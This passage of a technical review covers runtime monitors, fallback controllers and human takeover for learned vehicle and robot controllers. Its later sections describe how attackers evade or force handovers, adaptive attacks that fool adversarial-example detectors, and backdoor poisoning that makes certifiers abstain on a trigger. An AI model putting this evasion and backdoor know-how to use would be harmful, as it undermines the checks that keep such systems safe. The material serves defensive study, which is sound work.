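Their attack slightly shifts the system's state at some point in an otherwise safe run, as a bump in the ground might shift a walking robot. For every state along the run, the search simulates what follows 10 random shifts and 30 chosen by Bayesian optimisation, so a run of 1,000 steps takes 40,000 simulations. For a humanoid robot, where many quantities can change, they first identified the nine that had most to do with falls and searched only those. The guided search made the robot fall in 2.00% of simulations, compared with 0.38% for random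 shifts.

The results become training data in two stages. First, the detector learns from states labelled "unsafe" if they come after the shift in a run that ends in failure, and "safe" if they come from a safe run. Then a fallback, which Xiong and colleagues call the auxiliary policy, learns by trial and error. It earns a point whenever the detector classifies the new state as safe, plus a reward for staying further from failure.

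They tested 20 controllers in simulation. In the table, "defence success" is the share of attacks on the original controller that the detector and fallback prevented. The last column shows the results of a new attack on the complete system. The abbreviations in brackets stand for the learning methods that produced the controllers.

| Controller | Failures under guided attack | Defence success | Reduction in unsafe states under a new attack |
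|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper robot (PPO) | 5.27% | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Humanoid robot (PPO) | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Four-legged robot (A2C) | 1.26% | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| F-16 aircraft (PPO) | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum (DDPG) | 8.72% | 100% | 100% |

Across the 20 controllers, defence success ranged from 82.6% to 100%, and the new attack found 23% to 100% fewer unsafe states. The two measures can differ widely for the same robot. The hopper's defence prevented almost every attack designed for the original controller, but a new search still found 72% as many unsafe states as before. A detector and fallback change how the robot moves, and the combined system has weaknesses that the old attacks do not reveal.

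The defence had little effect on ordinary performance, changing the reward by 5.78% on average. Xiong and colleagues also varied how readily the detector raised an alarm, and found that more handovers made the hopper, the humanoid, the pendulum and two groups of simulated cars less safe. The fallback had only learned to bring the system back to states that the original controller could handle, so it could fail if it stayed in control for too long. More handovers did improve safety for the helicopter and the F-16. An engineer who is unsure about a threshold therefore can't assume that more alarms are safer.

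### Retraining while the fallback is in control

In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues turned every handover into training data. Their main test was a simulated rover that has to reach a target without hitting any of 12 obstacles. The fallback controller brakes the rover to a stop, turns it to a clear direction and drives off. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. A safety distance of 0.2 metres and an allowance of 1 centimetre for the gaps between sensors bring the minimum distance to the nearest obstacle to 0.41 metres.

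1. At each step, the decision module simulates the network's proposed action. If the rover would no longer have enough room to stop, the fallback takes over.
2. The system stores the rejected action as a training example with a penalty of 20,000 points.
3. While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing actions. The system simulates each one for a single step, calculates its reward and stores the result.
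4. The system updates the network after each of these steps.
5. The network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

The penalty was essential. In a separate test on a pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks only on safe actions by replacing every dangerous proposal with the fallback's action. All 1,000 test runs of each network ended with a dangerous proposal. Networks penalized during training for their own dangerous proposals made none in testing. Without the penalty, the training data contain no information about which actions to avoid.

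Of the rover's 10,000 runs, 456 involved a handover, and these produced about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested several versions of the network without a fallback, each from the same 1,000 starting positions. The last column shows the results of continuing the original training instead.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Original network | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates | 3 million more steps of ordinary training |
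|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would need a handover | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 | 78 |
| Runs out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 | 43 |
| Reaches the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 | 879 |
| Average reward | −9,137 | −9,969 | −5,315 | −684 | −3,320 |

The updates during handovers improved the network far more than a much larger amount of ordinary training did, probably because they concentrated on states close to the obstacles. But after 20,000 updates, more runs timed out than before and the average reward was lower, even though fewer runs needed a handover. Phan and colleagues state that performance increases with the number of updates, which is true only after this early decline. A network that regains control partway through its retraining may be worse at its task than it was before the handover.

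The same 12 obstacles were present in training and testing, so the results don't show how the retrained rover would do elsewhere. In further tests on the pendulum and a simulated insulin pump, retraining eliminated dangerous proposals in all 1,000 runs of each. But Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained these networks, which before retraining made such proposals in 976 of 1,000 pendulum runs and all 1,000 insulin pump runs. The rover is a better guide to what retraining could do for a working controller because it was fairly competent to begin with.

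### Retraining on deliberate attacks

The handovers in the rover study came from ordinary driving. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of retraining to deliberate attacks. Their network regulates the voltage of solar panels in a small power grid and must keep it within 3% of a target. The fallback is a conventional voltage controller.

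The handover rule comes from a barrier certificate, a function h that is positive in states where the fallback can keep the system safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module predicts h one step ahead and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. If the result is zero or less, the fallback takes over. Suppose h is falling by 20 per second and the largest error is 0.01. If h is 0.10 now, the prediction is 0.10 − 0.064 = 0.036. Subtracting the error leaves 0.026, so the network stays in control. If h is 0.07 now, the result is −0.004 and the fallback takes over. The rule also requires the state to stay within the range for which the error bound is valid.

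In a test with a controller that kept raising the voltage, this rule triggered the handover about three steps before the voltage would have crossed the limit. The rule therefore leaves the network in control almost as long as possible.

Damare and colleagues attacked the network by following its gradient from 100,000 starting states in each of three grid configurations. They found only 8, 6 and 5 states that made the network violate the voltage limit. With the handover rule active, none of these states led to a violation.

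They then ran the system from each of these states in turn and retrained the network whenever the fallback was in control. How long the fallback kept control depended on a setting m, roughly the number of steps for which the system should stay safe after the network regains control. In the first configuration, the fallback was in control for 56 steps in total with m = 2, 88 with m = 3 and 128 with m = 4. After retraining with m = 2, some of the adversarial states still caused violations in every configuration when the network acted alone, but none did after retraining with m = 3 or 4. More retraining is a likely explanation, since a higher m mainly gave the network more updates.

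Damare and colleagues conclude that retraining is effective at preventing later violations, but they tested the retrained networks only on the states they had used for retraining. If the violation rate had stayed at 8 in 100,000, a new attack from another 100,000 starting states would have had only about a 0.03% chance of finding no violations.

The retrained networks at least kept their ordinary performance. In the first configuration, the voltage settled in 60.4 milliseconds on average, compared with 67.5 before retraining.

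### Why a detector goes stale

The handover rules for the rover and the power grid remain valid when the network changes. They depend on a model of the system, what the fallback can recover from, and the action the network is currently proposing, but not on where the network tends to fail.

A detector trained on failures is different, because its labels describe one network. Retraining that network makes some of the labels wrong, because some images stop leading the aircraft off the runway and others start to. In this invented example, a detector with 99% recall checks 10,000 images. Retraining fixes 800 failures and causes 300 new ones, which cuts the number of failures by 20%. The new failures resemble images labelled "safe" in the detector's training data, and it recognises only 10% of them.

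| | Original network | Retrained network, same detector |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Failures that the detector misses | 25 | 287 |
| Recall | 99% | 86% |
| Alarms for failures that no longer occur | 0 | 792 |

Retraining makes the network safer on its own but the complete system less safe. If the fallback handles every failure that the detector flags, 287 images lead to a failure after retraining, up from 25. With these figures, nine new failures would cancel out the benefit of fixing 800 old ones.

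How much of the failure region moves depends on how different the retrained network is from its predecessor. Xiong and colleagues measured how much the failure states overlapped between controllers trained for the same robot with different learning methods. For two hopper controllers, only 13% of the first's failure states made the second fail, while 98% of the second's made the first fail. A retrained network should share more failures with its predecessor than two separately trained networks share with each other, so these figures show what is possible after retraining rather than what is typical.

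Outside vehicle control, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines monitors that read a model's internal values and can become outdated when the model changes. Retraining the monitor on the updated model gave a median recovery of 98% over 42 cases. This is encouraging for detectors in vehicles, although a language or image model produces new examples much faster than an aircraft produces failures.

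Adjusting the threshold alone may not be enough. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes between scoring dangerous cases higher than safe ones and setting the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm. A new threshold changes the number of false alarms but not the ranking of cases. If the new failures in the example above all score near zero, a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most of the safe images, so the detector would need new labels before a new threshold could help.

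Retraining the controller can also make the fallback out of date. In the system of Xiong and colleagues, the fallback's reward was based on the detector's scores, and the fallback learned to return the robot to states that the original controller could handle. If engineers retrained that controller, both the detector and the fallback would be out of date.

### An order for the updates

These dependencies suggest the following order for a system with a learned detector.

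1. Search for failures of the current network.
2. Retrain the network on them and check its ordinary performance.
3. Search again with the retrained network, and leave the handover switched off.
4. Relabel the images according to the new results and retrain the detector.
5. Recalibrate the threshold on new failures that played no part in training the network or the detector.
6. Test the fallback again, and retrain it if it depended on the old network or detector.
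7. Search for failures of the complete system with the handover switched on.
8. Put the new network, detector, threshold and fallback into service together.

Retraining the detector before the network would waste the work, because the detector's labels would be out of date as soon as the network changed. The handover has to be off in step 3. Otherwise, the fallback would prevent many of the failures, and the new data would contain mainly failures that the old detector had missed. Step 7 is necessary because, as the hopper showed, a system can resist the old attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. The old network can stay in service with its old detector until step 8.

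For the taxiing aircraft, a second round should take less time than the first. The rendered images depend only on the aircraft's state and the conditions, so engineers can reuse them. They would still have to run the images through the retrained network and retrain the tube and the detector. Training took 2 hours for the tube and 1.5 hours for the detector.

Recalibration becomes harder as the network improves, because failures become rarer but guaranteeing a recall of 99.5% still takes 199 of them. If every run in which Phan and colleagues' rover needed a handover counted as a failure, the original network would produce 199 failures in about 2,000 runs, while the retrained network would need almost 25,000.

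The full sequence also takes too long for a network that changes during every handover. A rule based on the fallback's abilities suits such a network better, if engineers can work out which states the fallback can recover from. Working out those states is much harder when the danger depends on what a camera image shows, as in the taxiing task. A learned detector is then easier to build, but it limits the network to occasional, complete updates.

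### What newer systems update

Much of the recent work leaves the controller unchanged, as Xiong and colleagues did. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a robot arm that retraces its recent movements when a monitor predicts a failure, after which the same network resumes control. This fallback requires no training, so it can't become outdated as a learned one can. *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) adds recovery components to three existing controllers without retraining them. In one type of outage, the number of completed runs out of 96 rose from 70 to 92, from 66 to 94 and from 57 to 78. In another type, the gains were only one, five and zero runs.

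*Streaming Failure Forecasting* keeps the controller fixed and updates the monitor. After each run, the system adjusts the last layer of the monitor's network based on whether the robot succeeded. It changes the threshold only after successful runs. This lets the monitor adapt to changes in the robot's surroundings, and the same method might help after retraining. But it requires the true outcome of every run, and once a fallback has taken over, nobody knows whether the original controller would have failed. Simulating that controller's proposals, as Phan and colleagues did, can supply part of the missing information.

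Other designs let the controller learn during operation. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), a later development of the Simplex idea, a verified "teacher" controller takes over when necessary and also corrects the learning "student". Its safety guarantee does not depend on whether the student's training succeeds. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes a group of robots with monitors that trigger human intervention when they predict a problem. Each round's data, including the interventions, are used to train both the next controller and the next monitors. This keeps the monitors matched to the current controller, which the taxiing study did not attempt.

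*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) comes closest to testing retraining and handover together. It compares a robot arm's original controller, the same controller with a stop at the alarm, and an updated controller. When the task is to place a wine bottle on a rack, stopping protects the arm but leaves the task unfinished, so the controller also has to be updated. On another test system, retraining the controller and its monitor together eliminated all alarms from the same starting states.

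Fewer alarms do not necessarily mean a safer system, though. Another test system in the same study had no controller to update, so only the monitor changed. The system never left its safe region before or after the update, so the alarms that retraining removed were all false. Engineers have to count actual failures to know whether retraining made the controller safer or only reduced the monitor's alarms.

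It is unclear whether anyone has tested retraining, handover and recalibration together in this way. A direct test would run the retrained network with the old detector, with a retrained detector at the old threshold, and with a retrained detector at a recalibrated threshold. It would then run a new search on each version and count the failures and unnecessary handovers. Chakraborty and colleagues had most of what this test requires, including a retrained network, a way to label its failures and a method for recalibrating the detector, but they evaluated retraining and handover separately.

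## Can a human be the fallback?

A person can often recognise a situation that is new to the network. The main weakness of a human fallback is that people respond slowly, some much more slowly than others. How much this matters depends on the person's role.

A driver or pilot on board has only seconds to take over because the vehicle is moving. They can look out of the window, but they still have to work out how fast the vehicle is going, what the traffic around them is doing and why the system is handing over control.

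A remote operator either drives the vehicle over a data link or answers its questions while it keeps control. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, someone remotely driving a car at 15 metres per second sees it 4.5 metres behind its true position. Delay matters less for answering questions, provided the vehicle can wait. Waymo's remote staff answer questions rather than drive, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, citing a company blog post, adds that they get live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect. Sending these takes bandwidth, which may be scarce during a power cut.

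A reviewer approves or rejects individual actions before the system carries them out. If a taxiing aircraft has stopped and needs approval to cross a runway, the reviewer can take minutes to decide. The reviewer needs to know the proposed action, the current situation and what will happen if they refuse.

### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time here runs from a request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which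 drivers had no reason to hurry.

Some conditions had a large effect on the average. The last column below converts each difference into distance at 30 metres per second.

| Comparison | Change in takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s | +40 m |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s | +36 m |
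| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | −30 m |
| Request by sound, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s | −42 m |

The second and fourth rows rest on five or fewer studies each.

An average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety margin, because the risk comes from the slowest drivers. The 1.45 seconds is the spread between group averages, and individual drivers differ by more. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment it cites, young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. If these times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, one driver in 100 would take longer than about 7.5 seconds and one in 1,000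 longer than about 9.6 seconds. These estimates leave out drivers who never respond, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the reported averages exclude them too.

Nearly all of these figures come from driving simulators. Liang and colleagues compare them with four manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers on real roads, which took 1.14 seconds on average. The manufacturers' drivers were probably testers who expected to intervene, so ordinary drivers are likely to be slower.

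### Touching the controls and being in control

Takeover time ends when the driver first acts deliberately, which many studies define as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%. The driver still has to complete the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues found that other researchers recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds. These recommendations left an average of about 6 seconds after the driver's first action. In one of the studies they cite, 4 seconds was the shortest remaining time that kept collisions below the target rate. If the drivers on the phone had 10 seconds in total and needed 4 for the manoeuvre, about 5% would respond too late.

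*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harder braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that emergencies cause both the quick response and the violent manoeuvre. The two reviews disagree about whether urgency makes drivers respond sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that it did in urgent situations, while the other review found that urgent requests went with longer takeover times. An engineer therefore can't assume that drivers will respond faster when a situation is urgent.

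In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, Weaver and DeLucia (2020) combined 51 experiments and found that drivers took over less well when they had been doing something else, especially something that placed the same demands on them as driving. They found only weak evidence that shorter warnings made takeovers worse.

In most of these experiments, the car asked the driver to take over. If the runtime monitor misses a failure, the car makes no request and the driver has to notice the problem alone. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* lists such silent failures among the main influences on takeover time. A human fallback therefore does little to make up for a monitor with low recall, unless the driver watches the road constantly.

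### Bainbridge's argument

People are bad at monitoring a system continuously. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, writing mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to monitor a system that rarely fails and take over when it does.

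Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated system may perform like a beginner. An operator who has not been controlling the process also needs time to work out its current state. Even a motivated person can't keep watching closely for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

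A handover system makes the first difficulty worse, because the monitor hands over control when the network is likely to fail. A driver whose car handles dry roads by itself gets control back in snow or glare. If handovers happen once every 1,000 hours of driving and the person drives 300 hours a year, more than three years pass between handovers on average.

Zhang and colleagues found that people were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, which fits Bainbridge's argument because it shows that practice helps. But both takeovers usually happened in the same experiment, so the result doesn't show how quickly the benefit fades. It also suggests that average takeover times would be longer in real traffic. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of them had practised minutes before.

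### Alarm fatigue

More frequent handovers would give people practice, but if most are unnecessary, people learn to ignore the requests, which is known as alarm fatigue. Requesting a handover earlier is meant to give the driver more time, but Liang and colleagues cite a warning that drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond.

In the earlier example of rare failures, only about 2% of the alarms were real. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right about 98% of the time but would prevent no failures. High agreement between the reviewer and the network therefore doesn't show that the reviewer is paying attention. Engineers can check the reviewer's attention by mixing in recorded failures with known correct answers, which also gives the reviewer some practice.

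The important figure is the combined recall of the monitor and the person. If the monitor flags 99.5% of failures and the person wrongly dismisses 10% of those alarms, together they catch only 89.6% of failures. Conformal calibration gives no guarantee about the person's decisions.

The cost rule for setting the threshold treats the fallback's failure probability as fixed, but a human's failure probability depends on the threshold. Frequent false alarms make people less responsive (alarm fatigue), and very rare handovers leave them out of practice. Engineers therefore have to measure how well people respond at the alarm rate they plan to use.

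### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without input from the driver. It originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, and the version in force from January 2023 allows up to 130. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request called a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the system carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop with its hazard lights on.

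The sequence below is for a car that stays at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) until the manoeuvre begins.

| Time after the demand | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The system makes the request more insistent | 120 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Without a response, the minimum risk manoeuvre begins | 300 m |
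| 17.5 s | The car stops, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 412.5 m |

When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, which in this example means at least 412.5 metres before. The ten seconds are enough for an average driver, who would need about 2.7 seconds to respond and perhaps another 6 to complete the manoeuvre, but many slower drivers would not finish in time.

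The driver does not always have ten seconds to take over. If a load falls off a lorry and the sensors first detect it at 150 metres, a car travelling at 30 metres per second will reach it in 5 seconds. The regulation requires the system itself to respond to an imminent collision, with full braking if necessary. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car would stop in about 56 metres. The system must also keep operating throughout the ten seconds, although after a severe failure it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once.

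The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. When it does so, it gives a warning, and if the driver still does nothing, it issues a transition demand within 15 seconds. A driver who loses consciousness just after the last sign could therefore go 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. At 30 metres per second, the car would cover 1,650 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable only because the system can still drive. If the network had misread the scene, the driver would be relying on it in a situation it could not handle.

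### How the threshold sets the workload

With remote operators, the deferral threshold determines how many people the company has to employ. The average number of busy operators is

vehicles × requests per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

If 1,000 vehicles each make 2 requests an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the requests take 60,000 seconds of operator time every hour, which keeps about 17 operators busy on average. If a more cautious threshold leads to ten times as many requests, about 167 operators are busy.

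The company needs more operators than this average. With 17 operators, each would work 98% of the time, and a queue would form whenever several vehicles needed help at once. The standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length, gives these average waits.

| Operators on duty | Average wait before an answer begins |
|---|---|
| 17 | 82 s |
| 20 | 3 s |
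| 25 | 0.1 s |

A few extra operators nearly eliminate the wait when requests are independent, but they help much less when one event affects every vehicle. If all 1,000 vehicles request help at the same moment, 25 operators need 20 minutes to answer them, and even 167 need three minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

A surge like this delayed responses from Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. These delays added to the congestion.

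The delays may have hindered emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports from a later hearing that at least three Waymo vehicles directly obstructed emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo told the hearing that the surge also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews. The same event therefore overloaded both the channel cars used to ask for help and the one other people could use to report a problem.

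Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This is a threshold problem, because a rule that produces a manageable number of requests from a small fleet produces ten times as many from a fleet ten times the size, and many more still when many traffic signals fail at once. The company responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

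That change should reduce the queue, but it also leaves cars to make more of these decisions alone. Whether it makes the system safer depends on how often the staff used to correct the car. If they confirmed its choice every time, the requests added delay and no protection. Waymo's account doesn't include how often staff corrected the car, the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of staff on duty. An attacker could also try to cause such a surge on purpose, which the next section covers.

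### The cost of reviewing every action

Checking individual actions can take a lot of human time, as an experiment in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) shows. A person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had declared catastrophic. In Pong, for example, the paddle was not allowed near the bottom of the screen. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking.

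In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation. The classifier needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, and the program produced one in every 166 observations. The labour was therefore

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds

or about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Starting with such a program would have raised the labour to about 110 days without a break. For a harder game, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

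The game and the learning methods are old, but the multiplication still applies. The safer a network becomes, the longer a person has to watch to see the same number of failures. This is one reason to search for failures instead of waiting for them. Saunders and colleagues also suggest seeking out catastrophes to save labour.

They also had to slow the games down so the person could keep up, and they chose catastrophes that a single action at the last moment could prevent. In other cases, the decisive mistake comes hundreds of frames before the catastrophe. A reviewer who judges each action by itself could approve every step leading to it.

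### When the human is wrong

The human overseers in these experiments made mistakes too, even though they were two of the researchers and knew what they were looking for. In the game Road Runner, the classifier at first let many catastrophes through. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the rate of catastrophes by a factor of 20.

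Even a small error rate among remote operators adds up across a fleet. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the 1,000 vehicles in the example above receive two wrong commands an hour. A correct answer can also become wrong before the vehicle acts on it. If the operator's picture is 5 seconds old by then, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second has moved 7 metres.

The vehicle should therefore check a remote command before carrying it out, just as the decision module in a Simplex design checks the network's actions. Suppose a car stops because it can't tell whether an object ahead is a plastic bag or a rock, and the operator says it is a bag. The check then has to cover other dangers, such as a pedestrian who has since stepped into the road. If it only repeated the test that stopped the car, it could reject the command because the object might be a rock, and asking the operator would have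 achieved nothing. The car should also cross the object slowly enough to limit the damage if the operator was wrong.

### When a human needs an automatic fallback

A human can be the only fallback if the vehicle stays safe for longer than the person could plausibly take to respond and complete the manoeuvre. A delivery robot that stays parked until a person permits it to set off meets this condition. Saunders and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for their programs, in which the system blocks an unfamiliar action and a person decides later whether it was safe.

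A human often can't take over a moving vehicle in time. Suppose the alarm sounds when the taxiing aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline, moving at 5 metres per second and heading 10 degrees outwards. If its speed and heading don't change, it drifts sideways at about 0.87 metres per second and crosses the 10-metre limit after 2.3 seconds. A pilot who responded in 2.72 seconds, the average for car drivers, would be too late. If the aircraft instead braked automatically at 2 metres per second squared as soon as the alarm sounded, it would stop about 0.9 metres inside the limit, and the pilot could then steer it back without hurry.

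From the centreline, the same aircraft would take about 11.5 seconds to reach the limit. Most pilots would probably take over in that time, but some might not respond at all. If one person in 200 doesn't respond, the human fallback fails at least 0.5% of the time, however good the monitor is. An automatic stop that works in 99% of those cases would cut failures from non-response to 0.005%.

For most moving vehicles, the automatic fallback should therefore act first, or at the latest when the person's time to respond runs out, and the person should decide what happens next. The timing of the alarm then depends on the distance the vehicle needs to stop or recover, which engineers can calculate, and much less on how alert the person is. The fallback also has to leave the vehicle somewhere it can wait. In San Francisco, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and sent them back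 to their depots in waves. A car that could reach the kerb without waiting for an answer would have been less likely to block an ambulance.

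## Can an attacker evade or force the handover?

The San Francisco power cut overloaded Waymo's remote staff by accident, but an attacker could try to cause a similar surge on purpose by forcing handovers to the fallback while the network is working well. An attacker could also try to evade the handover, so that the network stays in control when it is about to fail. Evasion could let the taxiing aircraft run off the runway, and repeated forced handovers could leave it stopped where it blocks others.

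Evading the handover is usually harder than forcing it, because the attacker has to make the network's output wrong without setting off the monitor. Forcing a handover only requires setting off the monitor. The threshold affects both attacks. The table assumes that the monitor measures the exact adversarial distance and that the attacker can change every pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. It applies to images that the network classifies correctly.

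| Threshold | Evasion is possible if the original distance is | A forced handover is possible if the original distance is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 or less | never possible |
| 4 | 4 or less | below 12 |
| 8 | never possible | below 16 |

The last row is the 2ε condition from the section on thresholds. A higher threshold makes evasion harder and forced handovers easier. Chen and colleagues show that a classifier with a reject option can't avoid this kind of trade-off in the worst case.

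### Testing against an attacker who knows the monitor

Many tests of monitors use fixed attacks, designed to fool the network without regard to the monitor. Such tests measure how well the monitor recognises those attacks. An adaptive attack takes the monitor into account. For example, if a monitor compares the network's outputs before and after a noise filter, an adaptive attacker looks only for input changes whose effect on the outputs remains after filtering.

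*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten detection methods and found that an attacker could evade each one by targeting it specifically. Many missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the method.

Keeping the monitor secret is a weak defence, since an attacker may be able to buy the same vehicle and observe what makes it hand over. Engineers should therefore test whether an attacker who knows how the monitor works can evade or force the handover. Chen and colleagues test for both with two groups of attacks, one to find slightly changed images that the system rejects and the other to find wrong answers that it accepts. They count the system as having failed on an image if any attack succeeds.

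Chen and colleagues' results for CCAT, which rejects low-confidence answers, show why both tests matter. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered handwritten digits, so a test on unaltered images would not reveal how easily slight changes make it reject an image. It was also worse at resisting attacks that cause wrong answers than in its original evaluation, which they attribute to their stronger attacks.

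### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on how much easier it is to detect an attack than to classify the attacked input correctly. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at an image x up to a distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects the image.

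Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 for one that it accepts.
3. Use the label of the image found.

Suppose ε is 8 brightness steps and an attacker has changed an image by 4. The search covers every image within 4 steps of the attacked one. This includes the original, which the detector accepts, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the label must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

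The resulting classifier is computationally inefficient because of the search in step 2. In a shrunken runway image, each of the 128 pixels can take 9 values within 4 steps of its original value, which gives about 10¹²² images to check, far too many for a classifier that steers an aircraft. The theorem is useful for judging claims about detectors because researchers have studied robust classifiers for longer and know roughly what such classifiers can achieve.

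For example, suppose the designers of a new detector report 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8 steps, counting rejected attacks as correct. If they are right, the theorem implies that a classifier can reach 90% accuracy under attacks of up to 4 steps. The best classifier without extra training data reached about 79% when Tramèr wrote. So either the result implies a breakthrough in classification, or the designers tested the detector with attacks that were too weak.

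The implied classifier uses an infeasible amount of computing, so it might well beat any practical one. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has ruled this out, but argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but accuracy on new attacked images remains much lower. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, so a large improvement would still be surprising.

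Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier better than the best known one, and most of their designers had tested only against fixed attacks. One CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% accuracy at an attack size where the best classifier reached 30%. The paper describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art, which overstates some cases, since one implied 7% accuracy where the best classifier reached 5%. Another detector's test allowed changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest digit of a different class. Changes that large can turn one digit into another, so a good result on this test is better evidence that the attack was weak than that the detector is robust.

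Proven claims closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% for attacks of up to 4 steps, and a certified detector reached 37% for attacks of up to 8 steps.

The theorem also works in the other direction. A classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε by rejecting every image that has a differently classified image within ε/2. This is the kind of stability test that Chen and colleagues use, here with a threshold of ε/2. Greatly improving this kind of monitor therefore requires a more robust network, so retraining matters for the handover too.

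The proof covers classifiers, but the same argument works for a steering network if "correct" means within a fixed tolerance of the true offset. The argument does not cover stickers or painted markings, because researchers usually measure these by the number of adjacent pixels they change, and the step in which two distances of 4 add up to at most 8 fails under that measure. The theorem also counts every rejection of an attacked image as a success, so a detector could satisfy it even if an attacker could easily force handovers.

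### Making the network unavailable

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, study forced handovers in a system that uses a neural network's answer only if a certifier can prove it stable. An attacker can't break a valid proof, but can influence the network's training so that certification fails whenever a chosen mark, the trigger, is in view. The attacker could be a company that supplies the trained network or someone who contributes a small part of the training data.

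They describe the damage with a formula for the average utility of the whole system:

total utility = (1 − a) × model utility + a × fallback utility

Here a is the abstention rate, the share of inputs on which the system uses the fallback. Suppose utility is the share of taxi runs that finish on time, and the network achieves 95%. An attack then raises a from 5% to 80%.

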